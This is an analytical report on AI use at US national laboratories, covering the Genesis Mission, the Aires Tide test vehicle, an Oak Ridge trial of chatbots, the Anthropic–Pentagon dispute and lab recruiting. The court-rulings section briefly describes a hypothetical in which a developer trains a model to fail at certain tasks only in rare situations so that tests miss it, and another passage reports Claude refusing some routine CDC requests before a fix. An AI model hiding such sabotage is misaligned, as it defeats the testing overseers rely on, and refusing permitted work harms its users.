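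The centers could also write an open version of the benchmark, much as Los Alamos wrote SNAP to stand in for a program it can't share. MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques would be a good source of tasks. University researchers could look for bugs and argue about the scoring, while cleared staff compared results from the open and secret versions. If a model did much better on the open test than on the secret one, it might have trained on the open tasks, or one of the tests might be faulty. Only someone who could see both tests could work out which. The open tasks would become less useful as new models learned them, so the centers would have to keep writing more.

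## What has the Genesis Mission joined together?

The Genesis Mission is a federal program to speed up science with AI. It covers all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including the three that work on nuclear weapons, and about 70 companies and other outside organizations have joined. The open and classified sides share some leaders, suppliers and technical teams, but nobody has publicly described a model or dataset that one side built under the program and the other side used. The program's best-known product, a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide, came from the weapons laboratories.

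### One platform for 17 laboratories

President Trump began the program on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared it to the Manhattan Project and told the energy secretary to build a single secure platform for AI in science. The platform is supposed to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and datasets with AI models trained for particular sciences, AI agents that plan and run experiments, and robotic laboratories.

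Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that will pull rare-earth metals out of ore. An AI agent would search the existing data, run simulations on a supercomputer, send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory, and use the results to help choose the next batch. One project the department has funded, led by the University of Illinois, is using AI to design better ways of extracting these metals.

The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The list grew to 26, including fusion energy, particle accelerators and faster work on nuclear weapons. The mission's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that around 15 federal agencies have joined and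 committed more than $5 billion.

### Credits and cash

The program's biggest figures are for contributions that companies have promised, most of which aren't money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and NVIDIA among the first partners. They signed memorandums of understanding, which usually don't require anyone to pay for anything.

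In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments through the program's consortium, a group of laboratories and outside organizations. These included computing time, access to AI models, expertise and an unspecified amount of direct funding. By October, 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). NVIDIA promised $1 billion, the chip company AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the government earlier in the year, also contributed.

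| Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | No sum announced | Agreements with 24 organizations |
| December 2025 | $320 million | Federal awards, largely to national laboratories |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Partners' credits, models, expertise and some cash |
| Summer 2026 | $293 million | Federal funding for project teams |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and credits from 11 partners |
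| October 2026 | $159 million | Federal awards to 12 larger projects, probably part of the $293 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added to get a total. The partners' commitments came to $2.5 billion in November, less than the July and October figures combined.

A credit lets a laboratory use a company's chips, cloud or models up to a stated value. The company probably values the credit at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what the service costs to provide. A laboratory can't use the credit to hire a physicist or repair a microscope. Credits are still useful, since computing is one of the largest expenses in AI research. They may turn laboratories into paying customers later.

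The federal awards are smaller but can pay for people. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The 12 larger ones average about $13 million each. Universities, a fusion company and open laboratories lead many of them. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 teams.

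### What links the open and classified sides

The program's technical leaders come from both weapons and open-research laboratories. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), technical director Brian Spears is from Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, and deputy director Rick Stevens is from Argonne, which does mainly open research.

The technical teams also cover both. The Department of Energy describes a single data team that prepares scientific data from the department and NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency. NNSA has plenty of unclassified data, so this doesn't mean that weapons secrets go into a common pool. The department's *infrastructure team fact sheet* describes another team, which draws on experts from all 17 laboratories to design a platform that can work in "open, restricted, and classified environments". It also has to secure models and data at different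 classification levels. The teams will probably end up with several copies of similar software on separate networks, so the classified side wouldn't have to design its own.

NNSA nevertheless runs its part of the program separately. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Brandon Williams, as saying his job was "to run the dark side of that". The agency has its own Genesis lead, Charles Ball. A week after the order, NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for ideas on developing AI on classified systems and speeding up nuclear weapons development. The department had a separate request open for AI models in science.

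The classified work has its own computers and some of its own money. NNSA used weapons funds to pay Amazon $10 million for a pilot in a classified cloud, called the "Genesis Demonstrator", according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. NNSA's newer cloud for nuclear secrets will house its first regular Genesis work. *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026) lists faster discovery of new materials and weapons designs among the agency's plans for its supercomputers.

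The order did not give outsiders a new right to see classified information. To use the platform, university researchers and company engineers must pass vetting and follow the rules on classification and export control. A weapons designer with the right clearance can use the open models and data, plus the classified data their task requires. Anything leaving the classified side must still pass a release review, and Los Alamos plans to run classified and open work on separate supercomputers, Mission and Vision.

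Companies that join the consortium expect something in return for their credits, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains that members gain access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. IFP recommends software that lets each partner see only some of a project's data, so that companies can work together without exposing their secrets. This is similar to need-to-know, but it would protect commercial information as well as the government's.

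The weapons laboratories' own open research may connect open and classified work better than the shared platform does. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 Genesis projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). If one of these teams develops a good method for predicting how a metal ages, a colleague at the same laboratory could try it on plutonium. Separate organizations could also pass on the method, but they would be less likely to know who needed it.

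Williams seems more worried about losing touch with industry than with open laboratories. He compared AI to a river in which companies occupy the fastest water, and said the government could no longer take five to seven years to buy technology. If he is right, NNSA's most valuable link is to its commercial suppliers, and secret agencies have that link too.

### What Aires Tide shows about speed

Aires Tide is an 11-foot cone with sensors meant to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia designed and built it with the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons. NNSA (2026) announced it on June 24 and said it had cost one-fifteenth as much as traditional manufacturing and taken one-seventh of the time.

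An engineer normally sets up a design by hand, simulates it, studies the result and tries again. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI system to its simulation programs. An engineer might ask for a structure that would hold the payload in place without getting too hot, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several designs. It also helped decide where to put the sensors and power equipment.

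SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools. This is probably o3, because NNSA says the team used Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs o3. If so, the model was about six months old when the project began and 11 months old by March. It could still be useful because the simulations calculated the physics, with El Capitan modeling heat flow and vibration. A newer model might have suggested better designs, but it would have relied on the same simulations.

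The claimed speed depends on whether the timeline includes the drop test. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. But the drop test came later, on May 19.

| What the time covers | Time | Gain over two years |
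|---|---|---|
| NNSA's announcement | Not given | 7 times faster, against an unstated baseline |
| Design, construction and first tests | 5 months | About 5 times faster |
| Everything up to the May drop test | About 7 months | A little over 3 times faster |

Sandia doesn't say whether its usual two years includes a flight test. If it does, the last row is the fairest comparison. NNSA may have reached its higher figure by comparing only part of the process, such as manufacturing. Turner said the team had data for comparing times and costs, but the laboratories have not published it.

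The project also began in October, before Trump signed the order in late November, so the Genesis Mission did not start it, though it may have brought the project more money or attention. The vehicle is therefore weak evidence about the platform, although NNSA calls it the platform's first tangible demonstration.

Much of the saving probably came from 3D printing. A commercial printer made the body in under six days, as seven nested pieces. Sandia National Laboratories says printing them together instead of one at a time significantly reduced time and cost. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director there, also mentioned the fifteenfold saving while talking about producing the vehicles, not designing them.

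Faster design alone could have cut the project from 24 months to five only if design normally takes at least 19 months. The laboratories haven't published how much of the time design usually takes. AI and printing also helped each other, since a printer can make complicated shapes that would be impractical to cut from metal, so nobody can neatly divide the gain between them. A fairer test would give two teams the same printer and let only one use AI.

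The team also accepted more risk than usual. Sandia National Laboratories built Aires Tide as a demonstrator, not for production, so it presumably avoided much of the checking that a weapon part would need. Turner called the approach a "crazy variation" from the usual way of working. The engineers dropped two half-sized vehicles from a balloon at about 32,000 feet and recovered one. They got useful measurements, but the vehicles fell much more slowly than a warhead returning from space, so the test could not show that a full-sized one would survive reentry.

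More risk can be sensible for a test vehicle. If it really costs one-fifteenth as much, the laboratories could lose half of their vehicles and still get many more measurements for the same money. A real weapon is different because it must work after decades in storage. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that monitors Livermore, has a related fear that AI could speed up experiments in the laboratory's buildings until staff can't keep up with maintenance, waste and training. The Aires Tide reports describe no such problem.

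Turner said one challenge was getting staff at different sites to communicate and share design files. He didn't say how much of the difficulty came from security rules and how much from ordinary differences between computer systems. NNSA's new classified cloud may help, but the agency announced it after the test flights.

Aires Tide shows that weapons laboratories can work quickly with a commercial AI model and a commercial printer. All four institutions that built it belong to NNSA, and no published account credits a mainly open laboratory with any of the work. A secret organization with the same suppliers might have done as well.

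### What worked and failed at Oak Ridge

The open laboratories have published more about where AI fails. On May 1, 2025, before the Genesis Mission existed, 14 teams at Oak Ridge spent a day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in nuclear energy. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes what each team tried and what went wrong.

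The models were best at the early stages of research. One team gave ChatGPT-4.5 its notes on a fusion project and finished a proposal in a few hours. Another got a complete plan, including a budget, for testing advanced reactors. A third used AI-generated code to predict how materials degrade. The predictions accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the data, though the team struggled to get working Python code.

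No team produced code that was ready for regular use. The models gave some wrong values and bad citations, and they ranked known materials for fusion reactors without proposing a truly new alloy. Almeldein and colleagues thought the biggest limitation was that the models couldn't access or process the laboratory's own nuclear data. Even after many attempts, teams also failed to get working input files for government-restricted simulation programs. The models had probably seen few examples of these files, because people can't freely post them online.

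This was a one-day trial with no comparison group, and the teams judged their own work. A team might have written its proposal just as quickly on a whiteboard. The researchers also knew their subjects well, so they could catch mistakes that a beginner would miss.

AI companies have since replaced all these models, so the failures in ordinary programming are probably out of date. The problem with restricted data is more lasting, because even an excellent model can't use files it can't access. Almeldein and colleagues conclude that success depends partly on secure AI systems for classified data. The restricted side of the Genesis platform could help, and Oak Ridge could measure how much by repeating the 14 problems there.

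### Too many goals, and a dispute over money

In mid-2026 IFP criticized the program for having too many goals. Genesis had 26 challenges and a general platform to build, whereas the Manhattan Project had one goal. The department's request for research proposals then listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. IFP wanted the department to choose between the platform and the challenges, keep only a few challenges, and give each a measurable goal. It also recommended focusing on work that companies are unlikely to do, such as basic science and classified research.

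The department had limited room to follow the first part of this advice, because the order required both a platform and at least 20 challenges. Some challenges also have clear targets. The one for nuclear power aims to halve the time projects take and cut operating costs by more than half. But the headline goal of doubling the productivity of science has no agreed measure. Counting papers would be a poor measure because AI makes papers easier to write and the count would miss nearly all classified work.

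A second criticism is that the program takes money from other research. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), an interview for the American Institute of Physics, the program's director, Darío Gil, pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

The published funding figures don't settle the dispute. By mid-2026 the department had awarded $320 million and offered about $294 million more. A 2025 law provided up to $265 million in new money for AI, including $115 million for NNSA. Even if all $265 million went to these awards and offers, at least $349 million had to come from elsewhere. According to IFP, most of the funding came from the department's regular budget or from money that laboratories set aside for their own staff's research ideas.

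That isn't necessarily diversion. A fusion group that would have received a grant anyway may now have one with a Genesis label and some free computing. But if the department turned down a good experiment because it didn't use AI, the program did displace that experiment. To find out, one would have to compare the projects the department funded in each field before and after the order. The answer also matters to the weapons laboratories, which draw many of their methods and new employees from open science.

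More money from Congress would ease the conflict, but both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the department. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work. The laboratories are operating under temporary funding that expires on December 11, 2026. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the program's impact, and called the program a decade-long effort that could not succeed at the planned scale without Congress.

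## What happens when the government and an AI company fall out?

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March, NNSA paused the work it was funding that used Claude. A court order blocked the ban starting April 2, but nobody has announced whether laboratory staff lost access to the model, what they used instead, or when NNSA resumed its work with Anthropic. A laboratory that rents its AI can lose access because of a dispute between the company and the government. Running the model on the laboratory's own computers keeps the company from cutting off access, but the government can still order the laboratory to stop using it.

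### Two limits on a military contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over how the military could use Claude. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that kill people. That fall the Pentagon wanted Claude on its general AI platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to all but those two uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

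Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also thought lawmakers had not anticipated how much surveillance AI would make possible when they wrote existing laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch.

The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argued that federal law already restricted the disputed uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (Buntz, 2026, *Can your lab still use Claude?*). He also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Salem, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two sides had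 argued over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming nuclear missile. If Michael's account is right, the Pentagon had a reasonable complaint, because an attack might leave no time to call a supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. About an hour before the deadline, Trump announced the ban and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. No American company had received it before.

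### What the laboratories lost

In July 2025 Livermore made Claude available to its whole staff of about 10,000 for research, including work on nuclear deterrence and materials, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does mostly open research, also had Claude. Neither report includes the number of regular users at either lab.

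Trump's order applied to federal agencies, but contractors employ nearly everyone at these laboratories. Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from any "commercial activity" with Anthropic. Buntz reported on March 2 that federally funded laboratories didn't know whether they could keep using Claude. Compliance staff had to decide whether asking Claude to summarize a paper or correct code might endanger a government contract. Research organizations were freezing new uses of Claude, separating accounts by contract and testing other models sooner than planned.

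Federal AI rules often fit these laboratories badly. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a policy on buying AI that followed the administration's "unbiased AI" principles. The department excluded the contracts for running the laboratories because applying the policy to research was too complicated, and it promised to issue guidance later.

After Trump's order, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. NNSA also told its teams to "pause work" that it funded and that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Livermore gets most of its money from NNSA, so the instruction could have affected a lot of work there. Berkeley, which belongs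 to the department's Office of Science, probably had much less to pause. Neither laboratory has said whether it closed anyone's account.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on March 26, barred the agencies from enforcing the president's ban. The Department of Energy was one of those agencies, according to *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick. Lin delayed the order by a week, so the ban had been in force for 34 days when the order took effect. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) reports that the agencies sent copies of the order to their staff. NNSA may have ended its pause before or after the day the order took effect, since the injunction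 let agencies make the ordinary purchasing decisions they could have made before the ban.

| User | What happened | What is known about its return |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Paused funded work that used Claude, early March | Injunction took effect April 2; no announced restart |
| Livermore and Berkeley | Department reviewed all uses | Neither a loss of access nor a replacement announced |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to use Claude, February 28 | Nothing announced |
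| NASA | Ended at least some access, around early March | Began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, according to news reports |
| Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Lost Mythos 5, June | Agency was using versions of Mythos by late August |

NNSA's stop-work orders probably halted its joint work with Anthropic on nuclear safeguards, though the court's account doesn't identify the contracts they covered. Anthropic could still run its filter for dangerous nuclear conversations, because the filter doesn't need NNSA's computers. But it would have lost the experts who could tell it whether the filter was classifying new kinds of conversation correctly. A month without them matters little for an existing filter but could matter more for a new model. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, on April 7, five days after the injunction took effect. Neither side has said whether NNSA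 tested Mythos for nuclear danger before the announcement.

Some users could replace Claude more easily than others. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. The weapons laboratories already had OpenAI's models, so a Livermore scientist who lost Claude could probably have asked another chatbot the same question that day. A team that had built a research program around Claude would have needed longer to adapt the program to another model and check the results.

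### A second interruption in June

The June directive that made Anthropic switch off two models for all its customers was separate from the Pentagon's label. The administration cited what the company called unspecified national security concerns, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month, but it is unclear which dispute was responsible. One outlet ran DiMolfetta's story under a headline about the supply chain dispute, while another titled it *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In April, news outlets had reported that the NSA was beginning to use Mythos while the government was defending its treatment of the company in court. An agency can evidently lose a model it badly wants because of a decision made elsewhere in the government.

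### Two courts and two labels

The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each label in a different court. On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the president's ban and one of the labels were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, but the court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

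In early September Michael wrote on X that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

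The two findings are compatible. Anthropic can't change a model already on a military network, but it decides how to train the next one. A company could train a new version to do certain tasks badly and deliver it in the ordinary way. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude before using it and would probably notice an outright refusal, but a weakness that appeared only in rare situations would be harder to find. Nobody has shown that Anthropic planned this, and it would have a lot to lose if caught.

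After the two rulings, a laboratory's access to Claude depends on who is paying for the work. The Department of Energy's laboratories no longer face the president's ban. Wilkinson reported that on October 8, 13 days after the appeals ruling, the White House named Anthropic among the companies supplying tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. But the Pentagon can still bar Claude from work done for it, which is most of what Lincoln Laboratory does. If Livermore took on a Pentagon project, a scientist there might have to close Claude while working on it and could reopen it afterward. Anthropic said in September that it was considering a further appeal, so the rules may change again.

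### The price of renting

A laboratory that rents a model can benefit within months from years of a company's work, but it then depends on the company's terms, safeguards and relations with the government, none of which it controls. Livermore had no say in a contract for military AI, but the dispute over that contract threatened a tool the laboratory had given to its whole staff.

Smaller disagreements can interfere with research too. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A laboratory that studies explosives or dangerous microbes could easily run into the same problem, since its routine questions resemble those that a filter built for the public is meant to block.

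Doing open and classified work in one institution may increase its exposure to such a dispute. If a university and a separate secret laboratory had split Livermore's work, the university might have had to pause a project that NNSA paid for, but its chemists could have used Claude for everything else. At Livermore, an order aimed at the government could also apply to people doing ordinary open science. The NSA's experience in June suggests that the secret laboratory would have been no safer than Livermore.

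### How to depend less on one company

The easiest protection is to use several suppliers. The arms maker Lockheed Martin told O'Brien and Toropin that it expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single company's language model.

Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being cut off in any year, for unrelated reasons. A laboratory with one supplier has a 10% chance of losing all access, while a laboratory with two has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1). The laboratory with two would have more interruptions, since it has a 19% chance of losing at least one supplier (1 − 0.9²), but few of them would stop its work. The advantage of a second supplier shrinks if the causes are related. For example, an order against the most powerful models, like the one in June, could affect several companies at once.

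A laboratory needs a second supplier ready before it loses the first. The Pentagon's security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it to support top secret projects, three times as long as the six-month phase-out. A laboratory that looked for a new company only after a ban could wait a long time, unless it chose one that already had a clearance.

Open-weight models are another option, because no company can take back weights that a laboratory has downloaded. Staff can also retrain such a model on their own data and keep using the same version for decades. But open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones, and a weapons laboratory would probably refuse to use one from a Chinese company. The fear about hidden flaws also applies to open-weight models, since somebody else did the original training, though the laboratory would have as long as it liked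 to look for them.

A laboratory can also hold a commercial model on its own machines, as Los Alamos does with o3. The company then can't suddenly shut the model down, though it can still refuse to supply the next version. The court's finding about Claude suggests that a model on a government network has much the same protection even when a laboratory doesn't own the computers. Neither arrangement would have helped in March, when NNSA, which owns the Los Alamos site and its computers, ordered the pause.

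Better contracts could help laboratories in the next dispute with an AI company. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide telling its buyers to obtain the rights to change military AI systems with or without the supplier's participation, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Laboratories could ask for similar rights, including permission to keep and retrain a model after a contract ends. Frontier developers may refuse or charge a lot, because model weights are their most valuable property.

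A laboratory could avoid depending on an AI company by building its own model, as Los Alamos has proposed. It would still need chips from outside suppliers and money from Congress, and it would give up much of the speed that made renting attractive. Relying on that model alone would be a very expensive way to guard against a dispute with a company.

A cheaper plan would be to rent models from two companies and keep an open-weight model installed and approved on the classified network. The open-weight model would only have to keep essential work going for a month or two while lawyers and officials argued, so it wouldn't need to match the best commercial one. The laboratory could regularly compare all three models on its unclassified test problems, so staff would know in advance which tasks the backup could handle.

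## Can the laboratories recruit AI researchers and still guard secrets?

The three weapons laboratories recruit many scientists through open research and move some of them to classified work once they have clearances. In fiscal 2025, more than half of the postdocs at each laboratory spent some of their time on projects the laboratory had chosen itself. But about half as many postdocs became permanent staff that year as in 2022, and frontier AI developers pay far more than the laboratories do. Since April 2025, the law has also barred many citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from these laboratories, and some members of Congress want to extend the restriction to laboratories that do mainly open work.

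### From open research to secret work

After earning a doctorate in chemistry, Cole Pruitt joined Livermore as a postdoc in 2019 and worked on predicting nuclear reactions in unstable atoms, such as those that form when neutron stars merge. Pruitt is now on the permanent staff of the Design Physics Division, part of the laboratory's weapons program, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LDRD FY25 Program Overview* (2026). The open research won Pruitt a national award for young nuclear physicists and was good preparation for the new job.

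Los Alamos encourages this kind of move by reducing its central funding for some postdoctoral fellows each year. Its internal research fund covers the full cost of the first year, 66% of the second and 33% of a third. Fellows make up the difference by working for the laboratory's regular programs, which often leads to a long-term career there, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report*.

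Laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD) pays for ideas that come from a laboratory's own staff. The laboratory collects the money as part of the overhead it charges its customers. Los Alamos spent about $55,000 on LDRD for every $1 million of other work in fiscal 2025. The law requires the weapons laboratories to spend between 5% and 7% this way, while other contractor-run laboratories have a ceiling of 6% and no minimum, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The department's 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on LDRD in fiscal 2025, two-thirds of it at the three weapons laboratories.

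The spending figures below come from the Department of Energy, and the other Sandia figures come from Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Fiscal 2025 | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDRD spending | $227 million (5.54%) | $177 million (5.92%) | $265 million (5.48%) |
| Postdocs with LDRD support | 439 of 701 (63%) | 205 (55%) | 278 of 486 (57%) |
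| Publications that depended on LDRD | 830 of 2,157 (38%) | 407 of 1,079 (38%) | 418 of 1,252 (33%) |
| Postdocs who became staff | 65 | About 63 | 36 |
| The same in fiscal 2022 | 120 | About 94 | 94 |

A twentieth of the budget therefore supports more than a third of the publications, partly because much of the other work is engineering or secret and would not appear in a journal anyway. The postdoc figures slightly overstate the program's contribution, since a postdoc counts after charging only 10% of their time to it, or about five weeks a year.

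Still, LDRD gives a laboratory something to offer an AI researcher who wants to publish. One Los Alamos project uses generative AI to propose new heat-resistant explosives, which chemists then make and test. Another tests how well AI performs on the laboratory's own problems and examines what could go wrong. A researcher could spend two years on work like this, learn what the weapons programs need, and then decide whether to join them.

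About three-quarters of the people Sandia has promoted to its senior scientist rank since 2011 had worked on LDRD projects. This doesn't prove that the program made them better scientists, because the best scientists are more likely to win its funding.

### Fewer postdocs are staying

Together, the three laboratories converted about 308 postdocs to permanent staff in fiscal 2022 and about 164 in fiscal 2025. The number of postdocs barely changed, at a little over 1,500. (Livermore publishes only the conversions that LDRD supported and their share of the total, so its totals here are estimates.)

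Los Alamos has 701 postdocs, who typically stay for two or three years, so between about 230 and 350 should finish each year. If so, the 65 who became staff in 2025 were between about a fifth and a little over a quarter of those finishing. Most of the others presumably went to universities, companies or other laboratories.

The laboratories may have had fewer vacancies in 2025, or more postdocs may have turned down jobs there. The figures don't separate these explanations, and they cover every field, so losses in AI could be much smaller or larger than average. But a hybrid institution's recruiting advantage depends on postdocs taking permanent jobs there, and fewer are doing so.

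Clearances slow that step down. In late 2024 the government took about eight months on average to process a top secret clearance, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, and the Department of Energy's Q clearance requires a similar investigation. Eight months is nearly a quarter of a three-year fellowship. A hybrid institution has an advantage over a wholly secret one here, because new employees can do useful open research while they wait. A wholly secret organization has to delay their start or find them nonsensitive work.

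Pay is a harder problem. Frontier developers commonly advertise base salaries above $300,000 for experienced researchers, plus shares that can be worth much more. Los Alamos gives a typical exploratory research project about $350,000 a year, so a whole project's budget might not pay for one of those researchers. Its postdoctoral projects can receive at most $200,000 a year, and they averaged about $94,000 in fiscal 2025.

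The laboratories can offer unusual problems, secret data and some of the world's fastest computers, but people who do classified work must accept that they can never take public credit for much of their best research. This offer probably won't attract many of the people who know how to train the best models. The laboratories may not need many of them as long as they buy models from companies. They need people who understand both AI and nuclear physics well enough to notice when a model is wrong, and a physicist who learned AI as a postdoc may be better at this than an expensive AI specialist.

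The pool of candidates shrinks further because normally only US citizens can get a Q clearance. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Some of the researchers from abroad have become citizens, so these figures overstate how many are ineligible, but a laboratory that can hire only citizens still misses a large share of AI researchers.

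### The 2025 ban

In December 2024 Congress used its annual defense act to bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia starting April 15, 2025, as Ambrose (2024) explained shortly before the vote. Those who are also US citizens or permanent residents are exempt. The restriction also covers nuclear weapons plants and sites that support the Navy's reactors, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

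The energy secretary can waive the ban for one person at a time. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* requires the secretary to certify to Congress at least 30 days ahead that admitting the person serves national security and will reveal no classified information. A background review must also find no unreported ties to a military or intelligence organization in any of the four countries. A laboratory might go through this for a famous scientist with a rare skill, but it seems much less likely to do so for an ordinary postdoc.

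The ban took access away from people who already had it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NDAA*, a notice to scientists who use its neutron beams, said the laboratory would withdraw physical and computer access from previously approved citizens of the four countries. A Chinese researcher at an American university could therefore lose remote access to the laboratory's computers. The laboratories don't appear to have published how many staff or visitors they lost, or how many waivers the secretary has granted.

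The ban at first mostly harms open research, since hardly any of these people could have done classified work yet. In the longer term, it harms recruitment. A Chinese citizen with a new American doctorate usually has a temporary visa. Before the ban, such a person could join Livermore as a postdoc, become a permanent resident, and some years later apply for citizenship and then a clearance. Now they must get permanent residence before starting, and by then they may have settled at a company.

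### How strong is the security case?

The best-known evidence for such restrictions is *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence about threats to research. The report identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdocs, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff.

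Strider's most worrying case is Yusheng Zhao, who spent 18 years at Los Alamos and held a Q clearance. In 2004 and 2005, Zhao led a project on very hard materials for the noses of warheads that burrow deep into the ground. Duanwei He, a postdoc Zhao had earlier sponsored, returned to China and in 2007 filed a defense patent for a penetrating warhead that used similar technology. Strider thinks Duanwei He probably used or reproduced the Los Alamos research. Zhao moved to a Nevada university in 2010 and joined a university in Shenzhen in 2016 through a Chinese government program for recruiting scientists from abroad.

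Other former Los Alamos scientists have worked on hypersonic missiles, jet engines and quieter submarines. At least seven have ties to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. The Chinese government also deliberately used foreign laboratories for training. A state program funded at least ten of the visitors and postdocs and required them to return to China afterward.

Strider therefore makes a good case that Los Alamos trained people who later helped the Chinese military. It does not show that they stole secrets or accuse anyone of breaking the law. About nine in ten of the 162 scientists were postdocs or visitors, who had no access to the most sensitive work. They could still have learned a great deal, because scientists pick up skills and judgment from their colleagues, and no classification guide covers these. But they could have learned much of this at a university too. Shiyi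 Chen, the central figure in the report, left Los Alamos for Johns Hopkins University and worked there for several years before returning to China in 2005.

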